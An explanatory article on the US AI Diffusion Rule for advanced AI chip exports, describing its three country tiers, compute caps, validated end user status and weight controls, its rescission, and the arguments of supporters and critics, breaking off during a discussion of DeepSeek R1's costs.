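# The debate over ranking countries to govern AI computing power

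## What the AI Diffusion Rule set out to do, and what became of it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that sorted the world's countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, under the title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and removed it from the regulations in November 2026, so the limits never governed the chip trade in practice. People still argue about them because no government has written a more detailed plan for deciding how much AI computing power (compute) each country may have.

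### Why governments can control chips

An AI developer needs people, data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Ideas spread through papers and employees. The valuable part of a finished model is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which a thief can copy around the world in seconds. Chips, however, are physical objects, and officials can count them as they leave the factory, pass through an airport or clear customs on their way to a data center.

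Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run advanced models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the AI chips that American companies design, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines that print the chips' finest features. A government with legal leverage over a few such companies can track most of the world's supply.

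The number of chips also matters. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of advanced chips working for several months, according to the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A regulator who wants to influence where such training happens can therefore ignore purchases of single graphics cards and look for large orders.

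### Export licenses, and the controls that came before

An export license is a government's permission to send a given item to a given recipient abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licenses for goods that have both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list of these goods and decides, item by item, which destinations require a license. It also publishes how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of approval," BIS grants the license unless officials find a reason to refuse it; under a "presumption of denial," it refuses the license unless the applicant persuades officials to grant it. A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying if the shipment meets stated conditions. A license requirement can also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between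 parties within a foreign country.

Many AI chips go from a Taiwanese factory to a data center in, say, Malaysia without ever entering the United States. They still fall under American law through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. Chip designers rely on American software and chip factories on American equipment, so in practice the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip.

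BIS first used these powers on AI chips in October 2022, when it required a license to send the most advanced ones to China. It had concluded that Chinese military and intelligence services would use them for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance, and that even small numbers of chips would help. A year later it extended the requirement to three of its standing country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include the Gulf states, Central Asia and the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

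In October 2024, BIS began letting data-center operators in countries subject to chip license requirements apply to become validated end users. BIS vets these buyers in advance, and they may then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment if they meet security and reporting conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule drew on both this status and the country groups.

All of this concerned particular places, and often small quantities. During 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies to consider how large quantities of chips might be used in unrestricted countries. BIS responded with a worldwide license requirement, citing among its reasons reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in such countries. The stated strategy was to have the largest clusters of chips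 built only where the risk of diversion or misuse was comparatively low. Diversion is the movement of chips from an approved buyer or country to a prohibited one. BIS wrote that other countries would still get enough chips to develop any model short of the frontier.

### The three tiers

The worldwide requirement had exceptions and review policies that differed by destination. These differences created the three groups of countries that commentators soon called tiers.

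The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS's two criteria for membership were government measures against diversion and an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security interests the country shared with the United States. Companies in these places could keep buying chips without a license or a numerical cap. In return, they had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the tier, or rent them to such companies for training frontier models, unless BIS agreed. This license exception depended on ownership as well as location, so the French subsidiary of an Indian company could not use it.

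Little changed for the embargoed tier, made up of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial, which also applied to companies from those countries when they bought chips elsewhere.

All other countries were in the middle tier, where the caps applied. This was most of the world, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Ten European Union member states were in the top tier, while the rest, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle.

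### How the rule measured compute

BIS measured chip exports by total processing performance (TPP) rather than by the number of chips, because one new chip may do the work of several old ones. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and an exporter can add up the scores across a shipment. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS was drafting the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). The license requirement began at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with a high enough performance density, so it covered the H100 by a wide margin.

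Dividing any TPP limit by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. The rule's allowance of 26.9 million TPP comes to about 1,700 H100s, and its country cap of 790 million TPP comes to 50,000. A buyer of newer chips would get fewer under the same allowance. The main limits, converted this way, were as follows.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
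|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any company from outside the embargoed tier | 26.9 million per company per calendar year | About 1,700 |
| License within the country cap | All license applicants in one middle-tier country together | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
| License within a raised cap | The same, after an agreement between governments | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025 to 2027 | Up to about 100,000 |
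| National validated end user | An approved company, separately in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to about 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company from the top tier | Shares of the company's own compute | No fixed number |

### Small orders and country caps

Under the small-order exception, universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses did not have to apply for a license. The buyer had to certify that it was under its yearly allowance, and the exporter had to send that certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The text of the exception, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, counts purchases by ultimate parent, so a large company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

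A middle-tier buyer needed a license for more than about 1,700 chips. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for the buyer's country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, and after that it would refuse. This cap was cumulative over the three years. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward it, nor did chips that had since broken down or left the country. Each application had to include a purchase order, so that companies could not reserve a share of the cap for sales they had yet to make. Every middle-tier country got the same cap, regardless of its population or the size of its economy.

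A government could as much as double its country's cap by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. BIS left a space in the regulation for the names of countries that had done so, but it was empty when the rule was published.

### Validated end users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips sent to validated end users did not count toward the country cap, so a country could hold more compute than the cap allowed. BIS expected the largest data centers to get their chips this way. It split the validated end user status it had created in 2024 into national and universal versions.

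Companies from the top and middle tiers could seek national status, one country at a time. A holder could build up to a limit that rose each quarter, from about 40,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to about 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS set the limit to stay about twelve months behind the cluster size it thought a developer would need for the most advanced models. Several companies could hold the status in the same country, each with its own limit, so two of them could have run about 640,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 in a country whose cap was 50,000. The text is unclear about what the host government had to do. One passage makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of national status, while another only allows BIS to seek assurances before granting it.

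Universal status was for companies from the top tier, which chiefly meant the big American cloud providers. A single approval let the holder build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed tier, with 180 days' notice to BIS before chips went to a new site. Its limits were proportions of all the AI compute that the company and its affiliates owned:

- No more than 25 percent could be outside the top tier, which implies that at least 75 percent had to stay within it.
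- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside the top tier.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States could place no more than 50 percent outside the United States, and so had to keep at least half at home.

For an American company with a million H100-equivalents, this meant keeping at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the top tier, including the United States. The company could place up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use the full allowance. These proportions applied only to companies with universal status. An American company without any validated status could still seek licenses for a data center in the middle tier, but the chips would count against the host country's cap.

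Both forms came with heavy security conditions. Data centers had to meet the strictest of the US government's standard security baselines for unclassified cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators had to screen staff for past work for the governments or militaries of embargoed countries, and show that their operations did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from those countries. Twice a year, they had to report to BIS the chips they held at each site. Applicants for national status also had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that the chips were still in the approved country, for instance by timing signals between the data center and secure servers nearby.

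### Model weights

BIS also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Without this requirement, limits on chips would have achieved little, because a company could have trained a frontier model in the United States and sent the weights abroad. Companies from the top tier could store such weights in middle-tier countries if the facility met the security standards. BIS would presume denial of licenses for companies from anywhere else.

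The control had wide gaps by design. It did not apply to models whose developers publish the weights, nor to closed models less capable than the best published one. Customers abroad could also keep using any American model over the internet. Validated end users needed permission to train a model above the threshold outside the top tier, or to rent out chips for such training to a company from outside that tier.

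### From publication to rescission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 13 January 2025 and began counting exports against the country caps that day, though companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet the most demanding security standards. On 30 January Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to prepare, arguing that the policy concerns behind the rule would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials". In May 2025, days before the compliance date, BIS said it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.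 In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for chip exports worldwide. On 31 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a license when the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer is located. On 19 November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and, in the same document, imposed a license requirement on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

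## The case for worldwide tiers and caps

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, expected AI models to become both more dangerous and more useful as they improved. In the rule's preamble, BIS cited US intelligence assessments that advanced models could aid military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help people without special training make weapons of mass destruction. For example, BIS said, a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could give a novice protocols and troubleshooting advice. BIS also expected advanced models to widen access to healthcare, education and food, provided that vetted organizations ran them under secure conditions. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told reporters that the aim was to keep the most advanced technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries,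 as Stoddart (2025) reported in *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*.

None of this requires a worldwide system, since the United States already restricted chip sales to China and dozens of other countries and could have kept adding to the list. Supporters of a worldwide system made three arguments: that smuggling moves from country to country, that the largest clusters of chips matter most, and that a general limit gives Washington something to bargain with.

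All three start from the premise that compute is the scarce ingredient of AI. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, Lennart Heim called compute a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, went further in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, calling compute a key bottleneck for every major AI company in every country, in both developing and deploying models. If developers learned to build equally capable models with far fewer chips, limits on chips would be much less effective, however many countries they covered.

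### Smuggling moves to the next country

BIS extended its China controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) predicted that if Washington put controls on Malaysia and Thailand, the trade would move again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. A smuggler needs only a company in a country where no license is required. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to BIS, that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries, and concluded that only a global license requirement would deal with them.

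That requirement served this argument more directly than any other provision. Under it, a large order from an unknown company would need a license whether the company was in Kuala Lumpur or Montevideo.

Officials would still have to know what happened to the chips after delivery. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said on ChinaTalk's podcast *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, recorded as the rule came out, that BIS had too few enforcement staff to search for diverted chips without a record of where chips and data centers were. He mentioned reports of a data center whose operators shipped out all its Nvidia chips after the company had inspected the site once to confirm they were there. BIS had asked the industry in 2023 about controls built into the chips themselves, and got a lukewarm response. Goodrich thought this left a scheme like the AI Diffusion Rule as the only way to keep track of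 chips.

This part of the plan relied heavily on validated end users, which had to report their chips regularly and let BIS inspect their sites. Heim argued on the same podcast that officials would do better to govern the use of computing power than to track individual chips, which are easy to smuggle. A validated operator has a continuing relationship with BIS and can check its own customers, as cloud companies already do.

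In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, read the caps as an admission that BIS could not police every buyer. Limiting the flow of chips worldwide would also leave less surplus to divert. A country that wants 200,000 chips but can have only 50,000 will probably use them all. But this works only where the cap is lower than local demand. Because BIS set the same cap for every middle-tier country, chips would have been scarce in India, while a small country with hardly any AI industry would have had plenty to spare.

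The worldwide requirement also left Chinese companies a way to use chips without possessing them. Heim pointed out that they could still rent time on machines in Malaysia or elsewhere, and BIS restricted such remote access mainly for training the most advanced models. As smuggling routes closed in one country after another, Chinese companies might therefore have rented chips instead.

The strength of this argument depends largely on whether many chips were reaching China through third countries, whether smugglers could relocate cheaply, and whether licensing officers could tell a front company from a real customer.

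### Keeping the largest clusters at home

AI developers have found that a model's performance improves in a fairly regular way with its size and the amount of data and compute used to train it. These regularities are called scaling laws, and Anthropic based its support for the rule on them. It noted that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. If that continued, the most capable models would come from whoever had the largest clusters, and a government could influence where they were built by limiting cluster size, without interfering with a hospital or a bank that wanted a few hundred chips.

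Supporters thought the limits left ample room for such buyers. Harithas put the price of 50,000 H100s, the standard country cap, at about $1.25 billion. Carnegie observed that most data centers hold far fewer. Goodrich compared the cap with the fastest supercomputer in the United States, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had just installed to model nuclear weapons. It has 44,000 graphics processors, so any middle-tier country could have built one that size. He also thought a country like Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on getting its banks, utilities and hospitals to use AI than on building its own data centers, since its companies could still reach American models over the internet.

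The country cap also restricted little in absolute terms. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its rated speed, a common rate in large training runs, performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the control on model weights, in about 58 days. The cap alone would not have stopped a middle-tier government that put its whole allowance in one place and found the engineers from training such a model.

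The limits could hold other countries back relative to the leaders. Harithas described the goal as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier. BIS fixed the country cap until the end of 2027, although chips would keep improving. By Harithas's figures, 50,000 H100s provide the same computing power as about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s. That amount would be a shrinking share of what the leading developers were using. The scale argument therefore depends on leading developers continuing to move to larger clusters. If they stopped, countries with a fixed allowance would catch up.

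It was already somewhat unclear which chips mattered. Heim noted that models also give better results with more computing time per answer, which blurs the line between training a model and using it. The rule did not cover Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running finished models, so middle-tier countries could buy as many as they liked.

Supporters also wanted to stop the data-center industry from leaving the United States. The Biden administration's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential not to offshore AI and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Harithas wrote that cloud companies go where power is cheap, permits are easy to get and governments offer incentives. Goodrich saw a precedent in chipmaking, where generous subsidies from Asian governments had helped to cut the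 US share of world production from nearly 40 percent in 1990 to less than 20 percent. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had the money to subsidize data centers in the same way. Anthropic made a similar comparison with solar panels and batteries, and warned that within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centers for its own computing.

BIS addressed this concern by requiring American companies with universal validated status to keep at least 50 percent of their compute at home and at least 75 percent in the top tier. Heim was confident that officials had chosen these numbers knowing that the United States already had more than half of the world's AI compute and the top tier more than three-quarters. The rule would have preserved this distribution by holding each large company to it separately. This part of the policy had support in both parties. After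 the Trump administration promised a replacement rule, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked it to keep provisions that encouraged companies to locate most of their frontier-training compute in the United States.

Carnegie considered but rejected a stricter policy of keeping nearly all advanced chips in the United States. American companies could not get enough electricity at home quickly enough, and would have to slow down without sites in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway. Washington also needed Japan and the Netherlands to keep withholding chipmaking equipment from China, which they might refuse to do if they could not buy chips themselves. Allowing a top tier of allies unlimited chips avoided both problems.

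The offshoring argument depends on two factual premises: that large training clusters would have moved to the middle tier without limits, and that chips refused to foreign buyers would end up in American or allied data centers. Anthropic thought the second was true because chips and grid equipment were too scarce to build on a large scale both at home and abroad. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, another guest on the podcast, was less sure because he thought the West lacked the data-center space for many of the chips.

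### Chips in exchange for security standards

Before the rule, a company in India or Malaysia could buy American AI chips without a license, so BIS had little to offer either country in return for better security. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that BIS gained leverage over data-center operators by making worldwide export restrictions the default and then granting exemptions on strict conditions.

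Governments could earn a doubled country cap, and companies could earn national validated status, which let them build well beyond the cap. To get that status, a company had to show that it did not depend on Chinese equipment, so Harithas thought the rule would in practice force countries to choose sides.

He also described how the United States might profit even from companies that failed to qualify. For example, an operator in Malaysia might borrow heavily to build a data center for the newest chips, then have to make loan payments while its racks stand empty awaiting approval. An American cloud company with universal status could bring in chips at once, so the operator would lease it the building. Local customers would then store their data there, train their staff on American software and write their programs for it, making a move to Huawei or another supplier more expensive each year.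 Harithas called the result a "de facto lock-in" of AI infrastructure worldwide.

Heim compared this dependence to the banking system. Customers get computing power on demand, and the country that hosts the providers can cut them off. Political scientists call such a position weaponized interdependence. Two months after the administration stopped the rule, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). It relied on a related premise, that whichever country leads in deploying compute around the world will have leverage over the rules for its use. The same premise can support selling more chips, since buyers don't become dependent on a supplier that refuses to sell to them. The case for caps also assumes that buyers will accept conditions rather than look elsewhere.

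Harithas doubted that they would do so for long. He expected the arrangement to last only as long as complying cost less than switching, other kinds of chips remained too inefficient for even moderately demanding uses, and China's own AI industry developed more slowly than Washington feared. Heim thought the most likely way for the policy to fail was for officials to assume that because Chinese suppliers could not fill the gap in January 2025, they never would. Goodrich added that the other policies all depended on separate controls on chipmaking equipment, and would come down "like a house of cards" if those controls failed and China could produce millions of good chips.

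The United States could also have gained leverage by negotiating a separate deal with each country, without publishing caps. Carnegie objected that the government lacked the staff for this. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, and had failed to reach a wider agreement with the Emirati government. With a standing framework, officials could approve ordinary orders by rule and save their negotiating time for the few countries that wanted more.

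### Anthropic's request for a stricter rule

Anthropic filed its submission on 29 April 2025, about two weeks before companies had to comply with the rule, and summarized it the next day in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). It expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as early as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to develop it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. On that timetable, even a short delay would be harmful. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the rule in force while considering changes, because Chinese firms were stockpiling chips before the deadline and would use any pause to buy more.

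Anthropic also wanted to tighten several provisions. The license-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s was worth some $40 million, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would place many orders just below the limit. It proposed a lower threshold but let the four government departments that review sensitive buyers choose the number. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before they could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Countries could move up a tier in return for good security. Anthropic also asked for more money for enforcement at BIS.

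Anthropic had a commercial interest in these controls. It needs large amounts of compute, and it said in its submission that American AI developers were short of chips. Limits on foreign buyers would leave more chips for companies like Anthropic, and tighter controls on China would hold back competitors such as DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose low-cost models had drawn worldwide attention that January.

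Its best evidence was about China. DeepSeek's founder had said the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint. The research group Epoch AI estimated that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese developers about threefold. Both suggest that controls on China were having an effect, but they are much weaker evidence of what caps on Brazil or Poland would have added. Anthropic kept arguing for strong chip controls after the administration abandoned the rule, including in Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025) that December.

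### Carnegie's version of the tiers

Carnegie's article appeared on 8 May 2025, when the Trump administration had signaled that it would repeal the rule but had not announced a decision. It recommended keeping the tiers and correcting what it described as the Biden administration's mistakes.

Most of Carnegie's proposed changes would have helped countries in the middle tier. It would have moved Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole European Union to the top tier, because it thought they posed little risk of smuggling and were important markets for American cloud companies. India would have stayed in the middle tier with a higher cap, because a country of its size was likely to use up 50,000 H100s quickly. Carnegie would have told every other middle-tier country that promotion was possible. BIS had provided for larger caps but had never mentioned a way into the top tier. Carnegie thought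 that an explicit route would strengthen the American bargaining position and make the system look less like a permanent exclusion of the Global South. It advised against publishing the exact requirements, to leave Washington room to negotiate. Harithas had similarly suggested an intermediate "Tier 2A", with higher caps and faster approvals, for countries that had large data-center investments at risk and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

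Carnegie wanted a stricter limit on small orders. It considered the license-free allowance of 1,700 H100s more than research or small businesses usually need, and worried that buyers could get around the limit by setting up several shell companies. Thirty apparently unrelated companies could have bought 51,000 H100s in a year without a license, slightly more than the cap for a whole country. Carnegie proposed cutting the allowance to about 300, so that the same purchase would take 170 companies. It also proposed doubling the allowance in each of the next three years to keep up with better chips, which would have raised it to 2,400, above the original 1,700.

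Finally, Carnegie would have dropped the rule that a company with universal status could place no more than 7 percent of its compute in any one middle-tier country. It thought the limit did little for security when the company already had to meet strict conditions and keep 75 percent of its compute in the top tier. Without the limit, a company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 250,000 of them in a single middle-tier country, rather than 70,000. Carnegie thus gave up part of the scale argument, since a cluster of that size could train very advanced models. It was in effect relying on an American operator under American security rules to keep control of such a cluster, even in a country whose government Washington did not fully trust.

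## The case against worldwide tiers and caps

Most of the prominent critics of the AI Diffusion Rule agreed with its supporters that China should not have advanced American chips, but they objected to limits on everyone else. Some said that caps would reduce American companies' sales, and others said that a ranking would offend governments whose help Washington needed. Critics also doubted that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could run such a complicated system, and that computing power mattered as much as BIS supposed. These objections are independent of one another, and only the last would undermine every kind of chip control.

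Several critics wrote before the rule was published and relied on a leaked draft. The draft's favored group had 20 foreign countries, including Switzerland and Poland, both of which BIS dropped from the final list. The draft also gave companies 60 days to comply, rather than the final rule's 120.

### Lost sales

American chip companies sell worldwide and spend the income on designing faster chips, which keeps them ahead and attracts buyers. The caps would have broken this cycle, according to *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Brookings expected countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to invest in supply chains beyond the reach of American law and to form closer technology ties with China. The same chips also produce graphics, analyze data and solve scheduling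 problems, so a shortage would hold back work outside AI too.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, worried that officials would misjudge how many chips a country needs. If Singapore could use twice as many chips as its cap allowed, a foreign competitor would supply the rest, as ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* describes. That competitor would then be well placed to win the next order, and the revenue would fund its next generation of chips instead of Nvidia's.

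Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the American software and cloud company Oracle, argued against worldwide tiers and caps in three blog posts. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, recalled that the Chinese company Huawei had won much of the world's telecommunications market, including most of Africa's, with cheap subsidized equipment. He wanted American companies to "flood the zone" with AI infrastructure before Chinese companies could do the same. Two months later Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, added that caps would save Beijing money, because customers turned away by American suppliers would support Chinese chipmakers that otherwise needed subsidies.

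A comment to BIS published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argued that the wide use of American models is a resource, because users around the world supply data that developers need to improve the models.

The companies making the commercial argument had a lot at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States and had lobbied against the rule alongside Microsoft and Oracle. China accounted for 17 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but BIS already restricted those sales, so the new caps threatened the company mainly in the middle tier. Oracle rents out chips in data centers around the world, and Glueck named it among the likely applicants for universal validated status. That status would have favored the biggest cloud companies because its limits were percentages, so a company with a fifth of a rival's chips could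 have placed only a fifth as many in any one middle-tier country.

Some of the critics' estimates of the damage were too high. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, wrote that the draft would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent. That is hard to reconcile with Heim's estimate that top-tier countries, which had no caps, already held more than three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Glueck and Brookings both pointed out that a company sending the maximum to each country would use up its middle-tier allowance in three or four countries. Glueck concluded that most countries would get nothing from such companies. But three or four is the minimum, since a company could have spread the same chips over twenty countries, and rival companies could have chosen different ones. Buyers without validated status could also draw on each country's cap.

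A cap reduces a chipmaker's sales only if it is lower than demand and the blocked chips then go unsold. In early 2025, chipmakers probably could have sold them elsewhere. Anthropic told BIS that American AI developers were short of chips. If so, Nvidia could have sold at home what it could not sell in Brazil. The longer-term worry about losing customers is more serious, but it depends on whether Huawei or another rival could supply enough usable chips to win them.

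This objection applies to any tight cap, no matter who sets it or how. A limit negotiated privately with one government would prevent the same sales as a published one. The objection is much weaker against tiers themselves, because BIS could have kept three groups of countries and a worldwide license requirement while setting the caps well above expected demand.

### Offended governments

Glueck compared the draft's list of favored countries to a country club and predicted that those left out would form their own, led by China. The final rule dropped Switzerland and Poland from the list, and he asked what they had done in the intervening weeks to lose their places. He also noted that Israel was now in the same group as Yemen, and that the groups did not match the ones BIS had long used for other exports. ITIF expected countries to campaign for higher caps, turning every revision into a diplomatic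 dispute. Daniel Castro, an ITIF vice president quoted in TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*, said that pressing countries to choose between the United States and China "risks alienating key partners". ITIF thought many would choose China, since only the United States was threatening to cut off their chips.

In May 2025, the Trump administration gave this objection as one of its reasons for rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) states that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

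The research firm Rhodium Group also warned that the policy divided the European Union's single market by placing some members in the top tier and others in the middle tier. It added that other governments might bring competition cases against the policy, because only companies from top-tier countries could get universal status, which seemed to protect American cloud companies from local rivals.

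Resentment matters to this argument only if it changes what governments do. The United States needed, for example, Malaysia and Singapore to investigate smugglers, and Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands were both in the top tier, yet Rhodium found that neither would stop its companies from servicing machines already installed in Chinese factories. The companies argued that Chinese engineers would soon take over the work. These two cases suggest that a country's rank did not decide whether it cooperated, but they don't show whether a lower rank would have led either country to refuse other requests. The complaints of middle-tier governments are better evidence on that question.

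The public ranking caused the offense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have required licenses everywhere and kept its views of particular countries private, or told middle-tier countries that they could earn promotion, as Carnegie suggested. A short list of suspect countries might cause more resentment than a middle tier of about 140, because each listed country knows that officials picked it out. In the November 2026 rule, BIS singled out five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerated evasion.

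### Rules too complicated to run

Glueck counted eight new acronyms in the draft and joked that it would do harm in proportion to their number. Complying would also be difficult. A company would have to add up the processing performance of every AI chip it owned, work out the 50, 25 and 7 percent limits, and recalculate as it bought more. Glueck asked whether replacing old chips would count toward a country's cap, and how the limits would apply to a bank that ran a cloud provider's machines in its own building.

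His best point was that the percentages let an American cloud company send more chips to a middle-tier country if it installed more at home, even to run video games. He compared this to making more oranges available for export "if you increase the number of apples used in the U.S." Yet a cluster of a given size in a given country poses the same risk no matter how many chips its owner has in the United States. The percentages made sense as a way to keep most of the industry in the United States, but they were a poor measure of how many chips a particular country could safely have.

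Glueck also found what looks like a drafting mistake. FedRAMP High, the security baseline for validated data centers, includes a control that he said requires the sites to be under US jurisdiction. Applied literally, it would have excluded the foreign sites that universal status was meant to permit. BIS could have fixed this by waiving the control, and it might have caught the problem earlier if it had published a proposal for comment before issuing a binding rule. Oracle and ITIF both complained that BIS had barely consulted the industry. Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal, arguing that no AI crisis was so urgent that it "can't wait 90 days".

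ITIF thought the caps themselves were the problem. An exporter could not know whether its sale would take a country over the limit unless some office reviewed and added up every company's sales. Licensing was already slow, expensive and unpredictable for the few countries that needed it. And if three companies each wanted to ship 10,000 chips to a country with 25,000 left under its cap, officials would have to choose between them. In the final rule, BIS in effect adopted first come, first served, so officials did not have to choose, but companies that filed their paperwork faster had an advantage.

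Brookings expected a different administrative failure, which economists call regulatory capture. The few companies with universal status would work closely with the officials who supervised them and would press for changes that kept newcomers out. Scarcity would raise prices, which would also benefit the approved companies. Oracle and Microsoft were among the companies best placed to profit from such an arrangement, but both lobbied against it, so they evidently expected the limits to hurt them more than approved status would help.

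BIS came to share the general complaint. On 7 May 2025 a spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Preparing to Rescind, Replace AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*.

Complexity is mostly an argument against this particular rule. BIS could have dropped the 7 percent limit, merged the two kinds of validated status and still had three tiers. ITIF went further, believing that any country cap would be impractical, however high. That would be true only if BIS could not keep a running total of licensed chips for about 140 countries, most of which would have ordered very few. Keeping that total is simple arithmetic, and far less work than judging whether each buyer is genuine. BIS may not have had the staff to vet buyers, but it would face that problem under any licensing system.

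### Whether more chips still mean better AI

A week after BIS announced the rule, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as o1, which the American company OpenAI had released four months earlier. DeepSeek charged roughly 4 percent of OpenAI's price, according to Rhodium, and published the model's weights and details of its training. It had built R1 despite American controls on the chips it could buy. Many people concluded that clever engineering could replace large clusters, in which case limits on chips would achieve little.

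The price difference is larger than the difference in efficiency, because OpenAI's price included a profit. Rhodium cited estimates that OpenAI earned a margin of 50 to 75 percent on such sales. If that held for o1, and DeepSeek sold at cost, R1 was about 6 to 12 times cheaper to run, rather than 25 times. That is still a large gain, but the cost of answering questions is weak evidence of how much compute a developer needs to produce the best model.

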